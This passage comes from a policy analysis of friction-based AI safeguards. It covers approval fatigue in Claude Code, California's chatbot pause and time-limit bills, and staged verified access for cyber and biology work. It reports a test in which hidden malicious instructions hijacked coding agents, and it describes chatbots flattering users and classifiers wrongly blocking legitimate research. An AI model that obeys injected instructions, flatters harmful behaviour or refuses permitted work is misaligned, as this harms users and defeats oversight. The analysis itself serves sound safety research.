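In both the engagement and timer groups, about half of the people who unlocked the standard chatbot never sent it a prompt. This suggests that people sometimes manage with a more limited assistant when the full one becomes available late. It does not show that they had lost interest in AI help, because they could still use the tutor-like assistant and had only a short essay to finish.

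### Slow answers that seem more thoughtful

A delay can also change how people judge an answer. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people completed writing and advice tasks with the same AI model, which began each reply after two, nine or 20 seconds. The researchers' software held the text back, so the extra seconds did not improve the answers.

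The longer waits did not measurably change how many prompts people sent or how often they copied the replies. But people who waited nine or 20 seconds rated the answers more thoughtful, at about 6.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.8 for those who waited two seconds. Answers were also rated more useful after nine seconds than after two, though a 20-second wait showed no clear advantage. Trust ratings did not change significantly.

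Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Only five said they had used the time themselves, for example to plan their next question. Few found the wait frustrating, so a 20-second delay is a small burden on ordinary users, but it also prompted little reflection.

If an assistant delayed a dangerous answer for safety, the user might mistake the pause for careful work and give the answer more weight. Telling users the reason for the delay could prevent this, but Tan and colleagues did not test such a message.

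### No study of violence or self-harm

These experiments measured screen time, offensive replies, reliance on AI, workload and people's sense that a text was their own. None measured violence, self-harm or crime. Twitter's software screened for threats, some of which may have been illegal, but the researchers did not report threats separately or track what happened offline. In the AI experiments, nearly all participants were paid volunteers doing ordinary tasks, with no reason to be angry.

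Another reason the evidence transfers poorly is that many people open Instagram out of habit, while a man who wants to hurt his brother already knows what he wants. Six seconds is enough for habitual users to notice that they did not really want to open the app. Some of the suicidal crises in the Innsbruck interviews lasted more than ten minutes, which is more than thirty times the longest chatbot delay that Tan and colleagues tested. A brief step might stop someone who asks a dangerous question idly, but there is little reason to expect it to last longer than a person's rage.

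Researchers have not often studied friction, even for phone overuse. *Digital Behavior Change Interventions for Digital Overuse*, a review of 32 studies, found that five used friction, half the number that asked people to monitor their own behaviour.

### Why people stop reading warnings

When a step interrupts far more harmless acts than dangerous ones, people learn to click through it. Browser security warnings are the classic example. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users ignored fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites. But Chrome users ignored about 70 percent of security certificate warnings, which often appeared on harmless sites.

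Frequent false alarms about legitimate sites or requests probably explain part of that difference, but they cannot explain all of it, because Firefox users ignored only about a third of certificate warnings. The two browsers worded their warnings differently and required different numbers of clicks, so design matters as well as repetition.

AI agents that write software make the same problem worse because they take so many actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for approval before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

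Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, because dangerous requests are probably rare, and someone who read every request closely might approve almost as many.

In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) rejected it. They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and its success did not depend on the length of the session.

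The decline from 17 to 5 percent is consistent with habituation. But testers missed about 83 percent of dangerous commands even near the start, so fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure. Some testers may have arrived already used to approving everything, and others may not have recognised the danger. They also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects. Developers protecting their own work might do better than 13.6 percent, but they would need a very large improvement to match the automated check. The results also come from Anthropic, which published them in support of a change to its own product.

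Frequent requests also lead people to switch the safeguard off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule to approve some commands automatically. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed. Constant interruptions can therefore result in less checking than rare ones.

People respond differently when they see an agent's whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. The gap shows that users don't approve everything by reflex, but it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

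Suppose an agent runs 100 commands and one of them is dangerous. If the agent asks the user to approve every command, a tired user has roughly a 5 percent chance of catching the dangerous one. If an automated check as good as Anthropic's showed the user only the commands it considered risky, and the user stayed as alert as the testers were early on, the chance would still be only about 15 percent (0.89 × 0.17). If the check blocked risky commands itself, the chance of stopping the dangerous one would be 89 percent.

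### Confirmation before purchases and messages

Anthropic drew the same conclusion and began making the automated check, called auto mode, the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. Harmless actions go ahead without asking the user for approval. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, the software returns to manual approval. In late October, Anthropic started extending auto mode to most of its Claude apps.

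OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called Auto-review. In a test Anthropic commissioned, attackers hid malicious instructions in material the agents read. The attacks succeeded 5.8 percent of the time against an OpenAI model in Auto-review mode and 19 percent of the time when it had full access without review. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

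Web-browsing agents mostly ask for confirmation only before a few consequential actions. OpenAI designed Operator, a browsing agent released in January 2025, to ask before completing a purchase or sending an email. Anthropic's browser agent, released as a test later that year, asked before making a purchase, publishing something or sharing personal data. Few of a user's tasks involve these actions, so habituation should be a smaller problem than in programming.

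All these checks are meant mainly to catch an agent's mistakes or an outsider who has tricked it. Auto mode, for example, checks whether an action matches what the user wants. When Anthropic tested it on real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions and 6.3 percent of manually approved ones. These figures exclude harm that users explicitly requested, which is the kind an impulsive person causes, as when a furious man tells his agent to send his brother a threat.

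A confirmation can stop an impulsive request only if some time passes between the request and the question. If the question appears immediately, a user who made the request while furious will still be furious. When Twitter asked users to confirm their own insults before posting, they mostly sent them anyway.

An undo window delays an action briefly so that the user can cancel it. Gmail can hold an outgoing email for up to 30 seconds, which suits mistakes that people notice at once, such as a wrong recipient. A message written in anger calls for a timed hold, which lasts longer and ends with a question. For example, an assistant could hold a threatening email until morning and then ask again whether to send it.

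The experiments with the app one sec support asking users at the end of the wait whether they still want to go ahead, since a clear option to give up had more effect than the delay itself. They don't show how long an agent should wait before sending a threat or emptying a savings account. British banks' payment holds don't show this either, because banks use them to investigate fraud.

A timed hold also makes it harder for an agent to work unattended, which is the main reason for using one. A user who leaves a long task running overnight may find in the morning that it stopped at the first question. Designers can reduce this problem by letting the agent finish everything else and holding back only the final act, such as the payment or the message.

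Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all the code he writes, often in three or four sessions at once. But when the agent reviews colleagues' code on his behalf, he switches back to manual approval and reads each review before it goes out.

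## Interrupting a conversation: pauses, reminders and time limits in chatbots

When someone tells a chatbot about their anger or despair, the chatbot's next reply may be the only thing to delay, since the person may not be buying or sending anything. California legislators considered two ways to do this in 2026. AB 1988 would have made a chatbot stop replying because of what a user had said. SB 1119, which the governor signed in September, will limit children's conversations based on how long they have lasted.

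### The PAUSE Act

Assembly Member Gail Pellerin introduced AB 1988, the Preventing AI User Self Endangerment (PAUSE) Act, in February 2026. It applied to companion chatbots, which California law defines as AI systems that give humanlike replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *AB 1988* (2026), general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also meet that definition.

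Pellerin changed the bill in April, as the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) shows. In the first version, if a chatbot detected a credible statement of intent to harm oneself or others, it had to acknowledge the user's distress, give contact details for 988 (the US suicide and crisis line) and say that a pause might follow. If the user then repeated or escalated the statement, the chatbot had to stop replying for 20 minutes.

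The April version kept the warning but changed the pause. After a second such statement within 72 hours, the chatbot would stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the chat. The moderator would follow the company's published policy, which could mean restoring the chat, cancelling the account or notifying the authorities.

The first version was a waiting period in the strict sense, since the chat came back after a fixed time whatever the user did. In the second, the user could not know whether the chat would return, or when, since the bill set no deadline for the review. Pellerin argued for the bill by saying that "every minute matters" when someone signals that they may harm themselves or others, yet a company with few moderators on duty at night could have left that person waiting for hours.

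In the April version of the bill, the human moderator only had to be an employee or agent of the company. The bill did not require the moderator to have clinical training or to speak to the user. The chatbot would display the 988 details during the pause, but the user would still have to contact a trained person themselves.

Reviewing every pause would have taken many staff, though probably not too many for a large company. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 million Californians use a chatbot each week, that half of the people in that 0.15 percent make a second statement within 72 hours, and that each review takes 15 minutes. The 15,000 weekly reviews would take 3,750 hours, which is the work of about 94 full-time moderators, before counting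 threats to other people and false alarms.

The man who is furious with his brother would have triggered the pause only if he had told the chatbot twice that he wanted to hurt his brother. Neither version would have interrupted someone who only asked for information.

The bill passed three Assembly committees with no votes against it (California State Assembly, *AB 1988*, 2026) and reached the Senate in May. In June the Senate committee cancelled three hearings at Pellerin's request, the last on 26 June. The bill appears to have died there. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), a state licensing board that had supported it, described it in the past tense in August. The session ended on 31 August, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), and unfinished California bills lapse at the end of a two-year session.

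### Is there evidence for 20 minutes?

The bill's findings state that, according to crisis counselling research, "time-based pauses can reduce emotional intensity and impulsivity", but they name no study. The committee's analysis cites no study on pauses either. The bill's sponsor, the crisis-care charity Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, wrote that timely human intervention can reduce the risk of harm "often within minutes". That claim is about help from a person, which a chatbot does not provide by pausing.

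Psychologists have evidence that interrupting rumination helps. In *Effects of Rumination and Distraction on Naturally Occurring Depressed Mood* (1993), Susan Nolen-Hoeksema and Jannay Morrow asked 48 people to spend eight minutes thinking either about their own feelings or about neutral things such as places and objects. Those who were already depressed felt worse after dwelling on their feelings and better after the distraction. The experiment supports giving people something else to think about. Someone who is only locked out of a chat for 20 minutes may keep ruminating and also resent the lockout.

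For anger, doing nothing seems to work better than venting. Brad Bushman's *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (2002) reports an experiment in which 600 students received insulting comments on an essay. Some then hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had insulted them, some hit it while thinking about getting fit, and others sat quietly. The first group ended up angriest and most aggressive, and the quiet group was the least aggressive. These results give some support for making a furious person stop typing about what angered them. But the provocation was mild and took place in a laboratory, and Bushman measured aggression by how loudly the students blasted noise at an opponent.

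The figure of 20 minutes also appears in couples therapy, where the psychologist John Gottman advises partners to break off a heated argument for at least that long so that their bodies can calm down. It is unclear whether Pellerin took the number from there, and advice about marital arguments is weak evidence for what helps in a suicidal crisis.

A 20-minute pause would have lasted longer than the time between deciding to attempt suicide and making the attempt for most of the patients interviewed in Innsbruck. But the periods of suicidal thinking reported in the phone surveys by Coppersmith and colleagues lasted much longer than 20 minutes, so the chat would often have resumed while the person was still in the same crisis.

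A more basic problem with applying these studies to chatbots is that a pause in a chat, unlike a firearm waiting period, doesn't delay access to a physical means of harm. It can prevent harm only if the conversation is making things worse or supplying information, or if the person uses the time to contact someone. Both are possible, but we can't tell from the length of a crisis whether either happens.

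### What California enacted

*Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), the first of California's two chatbot laws, has been in force since January 2026. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must by default display a notice at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, reminding the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The user can continue the conversation immediately. The company must also have a procedure for referring users of any age who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

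SB 1119, or Adam's Law, replaces the reminder with limits on children's use. It is named after a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office.

| | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Users the company knows are minors | Everyone under 18, or all users if the company does not determine their ages |
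| Interruption | A reminder at least every three hours | A limit of one hour per session and two hours per day |
| Can the user carry on? | Yes, immediately | Only if a parent has changed the limit |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 July 2027 |

The limits are defaults that a parent can loosen, tighten or remove. Under the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), nobody can change them if the child's account is not linked to a parent's. A 17-year-old whose parents take no interest, or who has good reasons not to involve them, therefore cannot have the limits loosened or removed.

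The time limits can also apply to adults. A company that prefers not to determine its users' ages may apply the children's protections to everyone, and it can then lift the time limits only for people it actually knows are adults.

Two gaps could weaken the limits. The law caps a "single continuous usage session" at one hour but doesn't define a session or set a minimum break, so a company might let a child start a second hour after a minute's rest. The daily limit also applies separately to the chatbots each company controls, so a child could spend six hours a day on three companies' chatbots without exceeding any limit.

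#### A six-month gap

For the first six months of 2027, California will require neither SB 243's three-hour reminder for minors nor the one-hour limit in Adam's Law. The part of Adam's Law that deletes SB 243's provisions for minors has no delayed start, so it takes effect with the rest of the law on 1 January 2027. The time limits and most other new duties apply only from 1 July 2027, as the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) also note in their commentary *Adam's Law*.

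SB 300, another bill that would have amended the same section, did not close the gap. An Assembly member had it moved to the inactive file on 30 August, according to CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026). Companies can keep their reminders voluntarily, and they must still refer suicidal users to a crisis service during the gap.

#### When a company must tell a parent

Under the California statute, a company that determines there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm must do at least one of two things. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that would put the child at risk of serious harm, or it can give the child a direct connection to 988 or a similar helpline. A company that always chooses the helpline therefore complies without telling any parent. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social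 media*, describes a stricter rule, reporting that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

A firmer duty applies if a company knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot. The company must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

An alert to parents adds friction by making it riskier for a child to speak openly, while a helpline button adds almost none. When a company notifies a parent, it must tell the child. It must also tell children with linked accounts beforehand that this could happen, so they know the possible consequences before they confide anything.

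### Do time limits reduce harm?

A time limit does not depend on detecting distress, so a child cannot avoid it by choosing different words. But it is poorly targeted at impulsive harm, because a crisis may begin in the first five minutes of a session, and most sessions that reach an hour presumably involve no crisis.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and the kind of conversation, but participants chose how long to use it. Lonely people may have talked to it more, so the result doesn't show that a two-hour limit would make anyone less lonely.

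OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer, which is a separate, technical reason to keep conversations short. A model may point to a helpline when a user first mentions suicide but give a worse answer many messages later. Starting a new session could therefore help even if the user's mood has not changed. Adam's Law reflects a similar concern, since it lists limits on long conversations among the controls a company might use when a chatbot remembers earlier chats with older teenagers.

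In 2019 China restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days, a discouraging precedent for compulsory limits on children's screen time. *No Evidence That Chinese Playtime Mandates Reduced Heavy Gaming in One Segment of the Video Games Industry* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common afterwards. The data did not separate children from adults, so a real fall among children might have gone unnoticed. Children could also have borrowed an adult's account, an equally obvious way to get round a chatbot limit.

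### What companies already do

Companies introduced many of these measures before any law required them. OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. The next month it launched parental controls, which let parents link their account to a teenager's and set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. If OpenAI's systems detect possible signs of acute distress in the teenager, trained staff review the case and may alert the parent. OpenAI also said it was exploring a way for teenagers to name a trusted emergency contact.

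Those controls worked only for families that had linked their accounts. Adam's Law reverses the incentive, because from July 2027 parents in California will have to link accounts to relax the limits. Lecher reports that OpenAI supported the law.

OpenAI's moderation policy, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, describes a mix of automated detection and human review, with possible consequences that include warnings and closed accounts. Closing an account does little to stop a person determined to continue. After one attack, OpenAI discovered that the suspect, whose account it had banned months earlier, had opened another.

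Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, went much further. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s within a month. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day at first and gradually reduce the limit. The company evidently thought a gradual end was kinder than a sudden one, but it published no comparison of the two.

Anthropic's approach to users in crisis is almost the opposite of the PAUSE Act's, which would have silenced a chatbot after a user's second threat of self-harm. Since August 2025, some Claude models have been able to end a conversation, but only in extreme cases such as persistent abuse, and the user can start a new chat straight away. Anthropic instructed the models not to use this ability when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

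#### Measured effects

Most published figures concern what the chatbot writes. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated model gave the desired kind of reply in 91 percent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. The replies improved, but these figures do not show how many users called a helpline or whether fewer harmed themselves.

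In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform for Increasing the Use of Crisis Services* (2019), Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock used software to identify people who seemed to be in crisis on Koko, an online peer-support service. Some received an ordinary referral to crisis services. Others also went through a short automated exchange about what might stop them from using a crisis service, with a response to each worry. The second group was 23 percent more likely to report having used a crisis service.

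The result relies on self-reports, and many users of such services never answer a follow-up question. Still, it suggests that showing a phone number on a screen doesn't persuade some people to use it, and that a little more conversation can help. The PAUSE Act would have shown users 988's details and a fixed set of encouraging messages just when the chatbot could no longer discuss them.

Reasonable evidence supports the helplines themselves. In *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes, Part 2*, Gould, Kalafat and colleagues (2007) studied 1,085 suicidal callers and found that their intent to die fell significantly during the call. The study had no comparison group, so some callers might have felt better after the same amount of time without a call, which would be an argument for a pause of any kind.

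### Taking a chatbot away from someone in distress

Supporters of a pause think the chatbot is often part of the problem. The committee's analysis describes a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, in which chatbots approved of users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 percent more often than human respondents did. After even one conversation with a flattering chatbot, people were more convinced they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel.

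The best argument for interrupting an angry user is probably that it could shorten the anger. A man who spends the night describing his brother's faults to an agreeable chatbot may stay furious much longer than he otherwise would. Researchers have not yet shown this for violence, and a less flattering chatbot might achieve as much without a pause.

The first argument against pauses is that they may cut people off when they have no one else to talk to. For more than a year, researchers at the institute Data & Society interviewed people who use chatbots for emotional support, along with therapists and developers. Oduro (2026), in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, reports that people turned to chatbots when they were alone, often to say things they felt unable to tell anyone else. They found comfort in these conversations even though they knew they were not talking to a human.

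*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 3 percent of whom said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The students had chosen the app and kept using it, the survey could not include anyone who had died, and nobody can check what would have happened without the app. Still, the finding makes it hard to assume that the conversation is always the source of harm.

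A pause could also teach people to keep quiet. The April version would have told a distressed user that if they said the same thing again within 72 hours, the chat would be suspended and a stranger would read it. The user's obvious response is to avoid saying it again. The same problem occurs in therapy. Blanchard and Farber (2020), in *“It is never okay to talk about suicide”*, studied 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent had feared practical consequences, above all involuntary hospitalization. Losing a chatbot for an hour is a much smaller threat, but users can avoid it much more easily, by rephrasing a sentence or opening another app.

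Pellerin's bill was meant to soften this. Companies could not describe the pause as a punishment or a violation, and they had to acknowledge the user's distress without judging it. But the company's policy could lead to a cancelled account or a report to the authorities. Users would presumably learn that from the policy, which the company had to publish, or from one another.

Organised opponents of the bill said little about isolation or concealment. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objected that the bill was too prescriptive, that its definition could capture people who were not in crisis, and that human review would expose sensitive conversations. It wanted the law to set safety outcomes and leave the methods to companies. A broadband association asked for a narrower definition of companion chatbots that would exclude general-purpose tools. These are companies'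 objections to a costly duty, but the privacy objection also applies to users, because people who tell a chatbot what they would tell nobody else may care a great deal about who reads it.

#### Slowing the conversation without ending it

Oduro recommends requiring chatbots to reduce the intensity of an exchange without stopping it, using clinically informed and tested "downshifts", and then to provide a clear transition to human support. A chatbot might give shorter and plainer replies, stop going over the same grievance, decline to discuss means of harm, and continue the conversation until a helpline answers. Users would have less reason to hide distress from a chatbot that does this than from one that stops replying.

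The evidence on distraction and the Koko trial fit a downshift better than a silent pause. But nobody seems to have tested the two against each other with people in crisis, and a downshift is harder for the model to carry out. The model has to detect the distress and then keep responding well through a long and difficult conversation, where OpenAI found its safeguards less reliable. A pause works as intended once it is triggered.

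Adam's Law has no exception that would let a conversation continue past the hour if the child is in crisis, though it requires a referral to a crisis service in all such cases. Companies must also take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. The legislature evidently wanted children to get that support from people. A child with nobody to turn to at home has to get it from the helpline.

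California's figures will not settle the dispute. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to a crisis service, and the PAUSE Act would have added the number and length of pauses. If such numbers fell after a company introduced pauses, it could mean fewer people were in crisis or more of them had learned to hide it. To tell the difference, the company would have to assign users at random to a pause, a downshift or an ordinary referral, and ask them in confidence some days later how they were and whether they had spoken to anyone.

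## Staged access: checks before high-risk technical help

Staged access depends on which checks a user has passed, whereas a chatbot's time limit applies equally to every user and request. OpenAI and Anthropic both use staged access for cyber security and biology, where an attacker and a defender may make the same request.

Suppose a hospital's security engineer asks Claude to confirm that a newly reported flaw would let someone break into the hospital's server. A classifier, a small AI system that screens prompts, flags her request as high-risk. Claude refuses or gives a limited answer, and she can then apply for fuller help. She proves her identity, says where she works and describes the job. If Anthropic approves, an administrator at the hospital switches on her access and she asks again. Anthropic monitors how approved customers use the model and can withdraw access.

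The limited answer may come from a different model. When a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, the software passes it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Approved customers can instead use the Mythos model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model, so customers who pass the checks get that model with fewer filters.

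### The cyber security programmes

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | Two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems to find their weaknesses | Two weeks, but currently longer |
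| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals for defensive work, on some models | None stated |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses only | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and specialised cyber models | None stated |

An individual applying to Anthropic needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their registration number, and every applicant describes the work. The Red Team tier also requires a track record. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier together with the US government. Applicants who qualify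 for a lower tier get it while they wait. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

OpenAI started its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals now need a paid plan, verified identity and a physical security key, and OpenAI withdraws approval from anyone who drops the required account protection. A member who loses their keys and starts account recovery must wait 48 hours. This wait protects against thieves, as does Singapore's delay on new banking tokens.

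Some safeguards remain after approval. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off until an administrator enables it and, in the Codex app, until the user also switches it on for a request. OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, for Blue members, and even Red members need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic forbids some things in every tier, including extortion and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

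### The biology programmes

Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. It expected to wrongly flag many legitimate requests or users as dangerous, but preferred that to delaying the whole model by weeks or months. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, which cut the biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85 percent in its tests. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it gives no figure for those it misses. The 85 percent figure also doesn't show what share of the remaining blocks are mistakes.

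After the update, Fable 5 still handed off requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic considered it unusable for professional biology research. The company has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program that lets researchers apply to use Mythos and other models with looser biology safeguards.

The remaining filters affect some fields much more than others. On one test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent, a gap that Anthropic attributes to the safeguards. The average loss is small, but the filters may block much of a virologist's work and none of an astronomer's.

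OpenAI grants trusted access for biology only to organisations. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its general models. Applicants must show who they are, that they may act for the organisation, and that the research fits its mission. They must also put someone in charge of watching for misuse by insiders, and tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect any. GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model, has a separate programme. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists three criteria for access: a clear public benefit, good safety oversight and secure control over who uses the model. OpenAI first offered the model to US companies in April and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September.

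### How well do the checks sort people?

Neither company seems to have published how many people apply, how many it rejects, or how many rejections it later reverses. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. The other evidence is mostly anecdotes from people who were frustrated enough to write about their experience.

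In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes being blocked after asking Claude Code about new configuration options in Git, a standard programming tool. The error message linked to the application form. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that Anthropic blocked a researcher one morning and approved them within three hours. The newsletter suggests that public work tied to a known organisation may have made the difference.

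A third researcher, who works for a large company, describes getting opposite answers in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum. The researcher says that Anthropic approved them instantly, while OpenAI rejected them as an individual even though the identity check had succeeded, and its support staff could not escalate the case. The companies may have applied different standards, or one may have made a mistake. OpenAI has admitted that a technical fault in its verification process led it to remove access from some individual members, who then had to reapply.

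### Permits to buy a handgun

For decades, some US states have run a similar system for handgun purchases, and researchers have measured deaths before and after the laws changed. Connecticut has required a permit to buy a handgun since 1995, even from a private seller. Applicants go to the police in person, give fingerprints, pass a background check and complete at least eight hours of safety training. Missouri repealed its permit law in 2007.

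Rudolph, Stuart and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Connecticut's Permit-to-Purchase Handgun Law and Homicides*, compared Connecticut with a weighted mix of other states with similar earlier homicide rates. They estimated that the law reduced gun homicides by 40 percent in its first ten years. *Purchaser Licensing, Point-of-Sale Background Check Laws, and Firearm Homicide and Suicide in 4 US States* (McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues, 2020), a later study by an overlapping team, followed Connecticut and Missouri until 2017. It estimated a 28 percent reduction in Connecticut and found that gun homicides in Missouri rose by 47 percent after the state repealed its permit law.

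The Missouri figure is probably too high. Homicides without guns also rose, by 18 percent, and a permit law has no obvious effect on those. If whatever caused that rise increased gun homicides by the same percentage, the repeal accounts for an increase of about 25 percent (1.47 ÷ 1.18). Each estimate is also based on a single state.

Even so, these effects are larger than the 17 percent that Luca and colleagues found for waiting periods, and a permit does more than make people wait. McCourt and colleagues also studied Maryland and Pennsylvania, which extended background checks at the point of sale without requiring a permit, and found no consistent benefit. Something else about permits must matter, whether it is the fingerprinting, the visit to the police, the training or the weeks the process can take.

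Evidence on where criminals got their guns suggests that the screening mattered more than the wait. *Preventing the Diversion of Guns to Criminals through Effective Firearm Sales Laws* (2013), by Webster, Vernick and colleagues, examined guns that Missouri police recovered from crimes. The share first sold in Missouri rose from about 56 percent before the repeal to about 72 percent by 2012. People who buy guns for criminals can easily wait a few weeks, but they have good reason to avoid giving their fingerprints to the police.

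The delay is a more plausible cause of the changes in gun suicides, which McCourt and colleagues found fell in Connecticut and rose by about 24 percent in Missouri. A suicidal person may have no criminal record and no reason to fear being identified, so the check often wouldn't stop them, but the training and paperwork would still slow them down.

### Customer screening for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order DNA made to a sequence they specify. Since 2009, many of the largest suppliers have followed a voluntary protocol for checking customers and comparing each order with the genes of dangerous organisms. If an order raises concern, the supplier asks who the customer is, where they work and what the DNA is for. Routine orders go through with little delay, so the system relies almost entirely on screening.

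Nobody can measure how screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids affects attacks, because attacks are so rare. Researchers can test whether suppliers notice a suspicious order, and the results are poor. In *Evaluating the robustness of current nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024) report that 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which were harmless by themselves. A determined buyer would need only one careless supplier, though the test doesn't show how many people the checks deter from ordering at all.

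In *Anthropic report*, the physician Céline Gounder (2026) points to gaps in DNA screening and notes that Anthropic's blocking of suspicious biology work was voluntary.

### Delay against screening

Staged access makes applicants wait, and it lets the company find out who they are and turn some of them away. This screening almost certainly matters more against planned attacks than the wait does.

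A serious cyber attack usually takes weeks to prepare, and a biological weapon would take months or years. Someone with a twelve-week plan can apply in the first week and do other work while waiting for the answer, so even a two-week review need not delay them. A requirement that takes a long time to meet is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic's demand that a small firm be at least a year old is in effect a one-year wait for newcomers, honest or not. It works by making a false identity slower to build, not by giving anyone time to calm down.

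A few days do matter in one kind of cyber attack. After a software maker publishes a fix, attackers rush to exploit the flaw before everyone has installed it. A two-day review could make an attacker too late, but it could also make a defender too late if they first apply on the morning of an emergency. The wait happens only once, so anyone who already has approval, for good or bad purposes, can start immediately.

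Staged access is a poor safeguard against impulse because people who have already been approved face no delay. An engineer who has had approval for a year and then loses her job in a humiliating meeting can still use the system that evening, unless her employer has already cancelled her access. This is one reason the companies' rules on background checks and insider threats are worth having.

The man who is furious with his brother would not qualify for any of these programmes, which cover professional work in cyber security and biology. Anthropic states that cyber approval leaves its other safeguards unchanged. If his question falls under one of those safeguards, he gets a refusal with no further stage to apply for; otherwise, he gets his answer at one in the morning. A company could build a programme for the chemist and the novelist who ask the same thing, but it would turn him away because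 he lacks a reason for asking, so the review time would hardly matter.

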